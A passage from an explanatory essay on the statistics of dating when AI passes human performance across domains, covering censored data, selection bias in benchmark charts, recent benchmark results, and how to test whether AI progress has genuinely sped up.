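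When the assumptions are untestable, an analyst can calculate the most extreme answers that the records allow. For the lowest possible share of finished crossings, assume that AI would not have crossed any of the lost domains in time. For the highest, assume that it crossed each of them immediately after the last check. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, give the formula, which the statistician Peterson published in 1976. In terms of crossings, it is

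share seen to cross by t ≤ true share crossed by t ≤ share seen to cross by t + share lost by t.

Among the 100 domains, researchers saw AI cross the human range in 40 by year 20 and lost track of another 40, so the true share crossed by then is between 40% and 80%. Narrowing this range using the same records requires a further assumption.

Among the six AI domains, crossing the human range would take at least 11 years for robots and 22 for StarCraft, and may never happen in either. The median for the six is therefore between 26 and 43.5 years. The mean has no upper limit, and its minimum of 25.5 years is a poor estimate of it. These limits describe only the six domains and don't include the uncertainty from having so few.

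The range narrows considerably if the analyst can confidently make the modest assumption that AI would have crossed no larger a share of the abandoned domains than of the domains researchers kept. The Kaplan–Meier figure is then an upper limit, and the share of the 100 domains crossed by year 20 is between 40% and 60%.

Wide limits can also be enough to compare groups of domains. Suppose AI crosses the human range within 20 years in between 70% and 75% of games and between 20% and 60% of other tasks. The ranges don't overlap, so AI crosses more often in games whatever happened in the lost domains. Willems and colleagues extend this to many characteristics at once. They assume a formula that links a case's characteristics to the probability of the event by a chosen time, then keep only the effects that put this probability within the limits for every type of case. Using their method here would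 need far more domains than anyone has recorded.

New tests would be better than any of these assumptions. At year 20, someone could pick ten of the 40 abandoned domains at random and test whether AI can now beat the best human in each. If it can in three of them, the estimate for all 40 is 12 crossings, and the overall share is 52%. With a sample of ten, the 95% range is roughly 43% to 66%, much narrower than 40% to 80%. The main obstacle is that many abandoned tests have no score from a human expert.

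### Measuring time in research effort

Calendar years may be the wrong unit if some domains receive much more research effort than others. Suppose two researchers spend 40 years on one task and 50 researchers spend eight years on another before AI passes the best humans. The second crossing is five times as fast in calendar years, but it took 400 researcher-years compared with 80 for the first.

Measuring effort instead of calendar time helps with abandoned domains, because the count stops when researchers leave. A task that received 80 researcher-years of work and then sat untouched for two decades is recorded as unfinished after 80 researcher-years, so the idle decades don't make it look harder. The censoring can still be informative, since researchers may have left because the task looked hopeless.

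Effort is also difficult to add up. Fifty people working for one year may achieve less than one person working for 50 years, or they may achieve more if they share expensive equipment. Chess programs improved whenever computers became faster, even if their programmers had no new ideas. A general language model may cross the human range in a domain that nobody was working on, which would look instant on an effort clock.

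An analyst could allow for this by keeping calendar years and letting effort change the hazard:

hazard = background rate + extra rate per researcher × number of researchers.

Suppose the background rate of crossing is 1% a year and each researcher adds 0.2 percentage points. A domain with ten researchers then has a hazard of 3% a year and a mean crossing time of 33 years. If everyone leaves, the hazard drops to 1% rather than zero, so AI still has an 18% chance of crossing within the next 20 years.

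Estimating the background rate would require testing AI on tasks that researchers had abandoned. The extra rate is harder to estimate, because researchers may move to a task when they expect AI to succeed at it soon. A rush of researchers just before a crossing would then look like its cause, even if AI would have finished at about the same time without them.

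## How can a real speed-up be told from one the sample creates?

A real speed-up would appear among all the domains where AI has entered the human range, whether or not it has finished crossing, while one created by the sample appears only among finished crossings, because a crossing that began recently must be short to have finished already. The fairest test is therefore to compare how many crossings AI finishes in different periods, relative to the number of domains where it could have finished one. This comparison needs more domains than anyone has recorded, and it has to allow for general-purpose models, which can pass people on many tests at once.

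### A chart of well-known benchmarks

Henshall's 2023 TIME article, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, included a widely reproduced chart meant to show that AI is surpassing humans at new tasks at a rising rate. The data came from *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 Contextual AI post by Douwe Kiela and three colleagues, which updated a chart from *Dynabench* (2021). In *Dynabench*, Kiela and colleagues wrote that machine-learning models used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance but now routinely did so within a few years on newer tests.

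The caption in *Dynabench* describes its benchmarks as "popular", and Contextual AI chose "well-known" language benchmarks for the update. Neither chart is a sample from a defined list of eligible benchmarks. The combined data, in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, cover 12 benchmarks and run from 1998 to 2023. Three test recognition of handwriting, images and speech. The other nine use text or computer code, and include tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and programming.

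TIME's version left out SuperGLUE, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, three of the 12 benchmarks. Contextual AI had identified BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as the only benchmark where AI still lagged, so TIME's readers could not see the clearest case of AI not yet reaching human level. But SuperGLUE had been one of the fastest cases, so the omissions were not all slow ones.

The chart also starts the clock late. For each benchmark, Contextual AI set the best score in the paper that introduced the test at −1 and human performance at 0:

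scaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|.

A line begins when researchers publish a test, which may be years after AI entered the human range on the underlying task. Suppose people score 90% on a task and AI's score rises by ten points a year. AI will take five years to match people on a test published when it scores 40%, but only two years on one published when it scores 70%, although it improves at the same speed in both cases.

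Contextual AI's comments don't describe steady acceleration either. Models saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year, and its successor SuperGLUE even faster. Researchers then wrote much harder tests and began giving models few or no worked examples, and the curves became slightly less steep. The large difference in steepness is between the language tests and the older benchmarks.

Selection can also happen in compiling an annual report. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about its data for 2022, Stanford HAI says it analysed about 50 benchmarks, included just over 20, and left some out because they had shown minimal progress that year. Some of those scores had little room left to rise, but dropping flat curves still makes the remaining ones look more typical than they are.

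### Recent fast crossings

The best recent evidence of speed is stronger than anything in the 2023 chart. Most of the next table comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, whose latest results date from March 2026, so models may since have passed people on some of the unfinished tests.

| Test | Best AI score | Human score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | About 3% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026 | About 60%, average person | Above average |
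| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 87.7% in late 2024, 93% in 2025 | 81.2%, experts in the field | Above typical experts |
| MMMU (college questions with pictures) | 88.2% in February 2026 | 88.6%, best expert | Just below |
| OSWorld (computer use) | About 12%, rising to 66.3% in 2025 | 72.35%, computer science students | Below |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | About 15% in 2023, 74.3% in early 2026 | 78.2% | Below |
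| GAIA (questions for an AI assistant) | About 20% in January 2025, 74.5% in September 2025 | 92% | Below |

In nine months, AI went from solving almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to scoring well above the average person. But the average person is somewhere in the middle of the human range. On the first version of the test, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a panel of people together reached 98%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on that version, far above the crowd workers' average and just below the panel's combined score.

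On GPQA Diamond, even the expert baseline depends on which experts are tested. The test's own validators scored 81.2%, but PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%, and using the lower score would give an earlier date for AI crossing the whole human range. The bottom of the range is even less reliable, because skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A program that guessed at random would therefore already be in the human range.

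The choice of person matters less when scores rise quickly. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted straight lines to models' scores by release date and found an average rise of 34 percentage points a year on MATH. At that rate, AI would go from the student's score to the medallist's in about 18 months.

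The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) tried to put models and people on a single scale. It used a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method estimates test difficulty and model capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The lab then added groups of people as if they were models, using scores from earlier studies.

| Group of people | Capability on the scale | When the best AI reached it |
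|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

If the forecast is right, AI will have taken about five years to go from the level of the average person to that of the top performer on technical and scientific tests. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. Because the forecast extends a straight line, it assumes a steady pace and cannot be evidence that AI is speeding up.

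The scale also depends on which tests the lab kept. It removed eight of 38 benchmarks because tests of common sense are easy for people and have historically been hard for AI. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts, mainly because the average humans had taken the common-sense tests and the experts had taken the difficult scientific ones. Removing those tests was reasonable, since a scale that ranks experts below average people is of little use, but the dates now describe AI only in domains where the same things are difficult for AI and for people.

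Few human scores support the upper end. The lab's list for technical subjects has two scores from top performers. A leading player scored 90% on GeoBench, a geography test, and the Olympiad medallist scored 90% on MATH. The AI data are also old by late 2026, because the strongest model in the database was GPT-5. The lab described elite individual performance as still out of reach and cited FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as one of the hardest tests. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

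### Completions per year at risk

If AI passes people on more benchmarks each year, it may be finishing each crossing sooner, or it may be crossing more domains at once. If each crossing under way has a 3% chance of finishing in a given year (the hazard), 30 domains would produce about one completion a year and 300 would produce nine. The yearly count is the right measure of how many tasks AI newly masters, but it cannot show whether crossings have become shorter.

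An analyst can check whether a speed-up is real by choosing domains without considering whether AI has finished crossing them, then applying the earlier formula, completions divided by years at risk, to each calendar period separately. Each year that a domain is at risk counts as one *domain-year*.

If the periods divide at the start of 2020, a crossing that lasted from January 2012 to January 2022 contributes eight domain-years to the earlier period and two to the later one. Its completion counts in the later period.

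Domains where AI has not finished crossing the human range matter, as the invented example shows. In that example, AI entered domains in 1960, 1990 and 2010, and the true mean crossing time was 30 years throughout.

| | 1990 to 2010 | 2010 to 2026 | Later rate divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 67 | 70 | |
| Domain-years, all domains | 2,000 | 2,110 | |
| Completions per domain-year | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
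| Domain-years, finished domains only | 1,170 | 510 | |
| Completions per domain-year | 5.7% | 13.7% | 2.4 |

With every domain included, the rate is the same in both periods, as it should be. Leaving out the unfinished domains removes far more time from the later period, so the rate appears to more than double.

A fair test can still be inconclusive if the numbers are small. Suppose AI finishes three crossings in one period and nine in the next, with 90 domain-years at risk in each. The *rate ratio*, the later rate divided by the earlier one, is 3. The usual approximation for its uncertainty uses the number of completions:

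standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √(1/3 + 1/9) = 0.67.

The 95% interval is then 3 × e^(±1.96 × 0.67), or about 0.8 to 11, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to an elevenfold speed-up. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 completions would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of nine or more falling in the later one would have been about 7%.

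A study that could reliably detect a doubling would need many more. With equal time at risk in both periods, a common formula gives the total number of completions as

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² = about 65.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). Other approximations put the number of completions needed as high as 74. Detecting a tripling would take about 26 completions, and a dozen would be enough only to detect a change of about fivefold. If the rate started at one completion per 30 domain-years and then doubled, getting 65 completions in total would take about 650 domain-years in each period.

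The six domains analysed earlier fall far short of this. Their 153 domain-years include one completion in the 96 before 2000 (draughts) and three in the 57 after it (chess, Go and ImageNet). The later completion rate is about 5 times the earlier one, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.5 to 49. The compilers also chose domains partly because AI had finished crossing them, so even this interval understates the uncertainty.

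An analyst can avoid calculating domain-years by comparing the share of domains in each group that AI crosses within a fixed time after entry. In the invented example, AI crosses 41% of the domains within 16 years, whether it entered them in 1960, 1990 or 2010. A real speed-up would raise that share in the later groups. But the comparison has to leave out every domain AI entered less than 16 years ago, though an analyst could choose a shorter limit.

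Both tests can miss a real speed-up if the later domains are harder. Researchers write harder benchmarks when models master the old ones, so the rate of completion could stay flat even as AI progress accelerated. Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence of this shift to harder benchmarks among the 60 they studied. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and expert-written ones were less saturated at comparable ages. An analyst should therefore compare similar kinds of benchmark in each period, though this leaves even fewer completions to analyse.

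### One model can finish many crossings

The figure of 65 assumes that the completions are independent. That was a fair approximation when chess, draughts and Go each needed a separate program. But a single language model can be scored on dozens of tests, and a new model may pass the human score on several of them the day it is released, so those completions are not fully independent.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 to study 96 model versions that had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure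 of 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. The two results are not fully independent, because both papers used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation and an average correlation of 0.73. The earlier study covered 591 models and used different tests, so the pattern doesn't depend on one leaderboard.

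Part of the correlation arises because later models are better at nearly everything. Two scores that both rise over time will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Krakauer removed the time trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that does unusually well for its release date on one test tends to do so on the others. The effective number of dimensions, which would be five if the tests were unrelated and one if they all measured the same thing, rose from 1.2 to 1.6.

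These correlations can't simply go into the sample-size formula, because they concern scores and the test concerns completion dates. Two benchmarks can rank models identically but have human baselines of very different difficulty, so that AI passes them years apart. But if completions come in groups of size m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, a standard adjustment is

effective number = number of completions / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

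Suppose the 12 completions in the earlier example came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They would give as much information as about five independent completions, and the interval for the rate ratio would widen from 0.8–11 to 0.4–24. A study with groups like these would need about 160 completions, instead of 65, to detect a doubling of the rate.

With more benchmarks, an analyst could measure the effect of a new training method more precisely, but would still have data on only one method. To predict how often such methods arrive, the analyst has to count the methods rather than the benchmarks.

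The common dimension may be weakening. Across four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. Zhu found that several dimensions predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. None of these studies tested robots, so they don't show that progress in language carries over to handling objects.

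### Calendar year, entry date and time since entry

A completion rate can rise because AI is improving everywhere as the years pass, because AI finds recently entered domains easier, or because it gets closer to finishing the longer it has been in a domain. An analyst would like to measure each effect separately, but knowing any two of the dates fixes the third:

calendar year = entry year + years since entry.

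The effect of a benchmark's age can be mistaken for an effect of its difficulty. Among the benchmarks studied by Akhtar and colleagues, English-only tests had saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months against 32.9. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that the difference in saturation largely reflected age.

Having more data doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an analyst has recorded these hazards perfectly:

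| Year of entry | Hazard in 2000 | Hazard in 2010 | Hazard in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 2000 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 2010 | Not yet entered | 4% | 8% |

At least two explanations fit these numbers equally well. The more obvious one is that AI's general abilities doubled the hazard in every domain each decade. The other is that domains entered ten years later started with twice the hazard, perhaps because people had picked easier ones, and the hazard in each domain then doubled every ten years as researchers learned how to tackle it. Under the second explanation, AI has had no general speed-up.

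The problem in this example is general. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard changes by α for each later year of entry, by β for each year since entry and by γ for each calendar year. Adding any number to α and β, and subtracting it from γ, leaves every predicted hazard unchanged. The data can therefore show the combined trend but not how much each of the three effects contributes to it. Separating them requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that newer domains are no easier than older ones. Selecting tasks at random from a fixed list would make that assumption more plausible.

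Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If the hazard jumped in 2023 in domains that AI had entered in 1990, 2005 and 2020, smooth changes with entry date or time since entry could not explain the jump, so the likely cause would be something that happened in 2023.

### When a common jump is good evidence

Someone who believes AI has sped up has a good reply to the argument about dependence. A real speed-up would look like a general-purpose model passing people in many domains at once, so it seems odd to treat that pattern as a weakness in the evidence.

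The reply is right if nobody chose the domains because of the result. Suppose a researcher drew 100 unfinished tasks at random from a long list at the start of 2020, and AI then finished two a year until the end of 2022 and 15 a year for the next three years. Because the researcher chose the tasks beforehand and kept the unfinished ones in the dataset, truncation could not have produced the jump. AI really would have sped up on those tasks, and probably on the rest of the list. The speed-up would be real even if all 45 later completions came from one family of models, though it would then be hard to predict whether another jump would follow.

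Old unfinished domains are especially useful for detecting a real speed-up, because their observation windows are long enough to include slow crossings. In the invented example, 19 of the 100 domains from 1960 were still unfinished in 2010, and about eight of those should finish by 2026 at the old rate. If 16 finished instead, a short window could not explain the difference.

Nobody has run such a study on crossing times, but there is related evidence from scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up, compared with a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The three were an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. A separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fitted best. These models showed a one-off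 jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

This evidence avoids the main fault of a list of finished crossings, because it includes scores whether or not the model has passed people. The choice of benchmarks can still bias it, and the three measures aren't independent confirmations because they draw on many of the same models. Epoch AI also found that several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures well, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

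A plausible cause strengthens the case for a real speed-up. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Henshall that developers realised around 2010 that larger models kept improving without diminishing returns, and began spending much more on computing power. That is a reason to expect faster progress since then, whichever domains a dataset includes, but it doesn't show how much shorter crossings became.

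The recent jump has not reached every domain, even for a single model. Stanford HAI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored up to 69.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, above the average person. The same model scored 8.9% on ClockBench, a test of reading the time from clock faces, while people scored about 90%. The best model on ClockBench in March 2026 scored 50.6%. A list of crossings completed by then would have included the puzzles, if the standard was the average person, but not clock reading.
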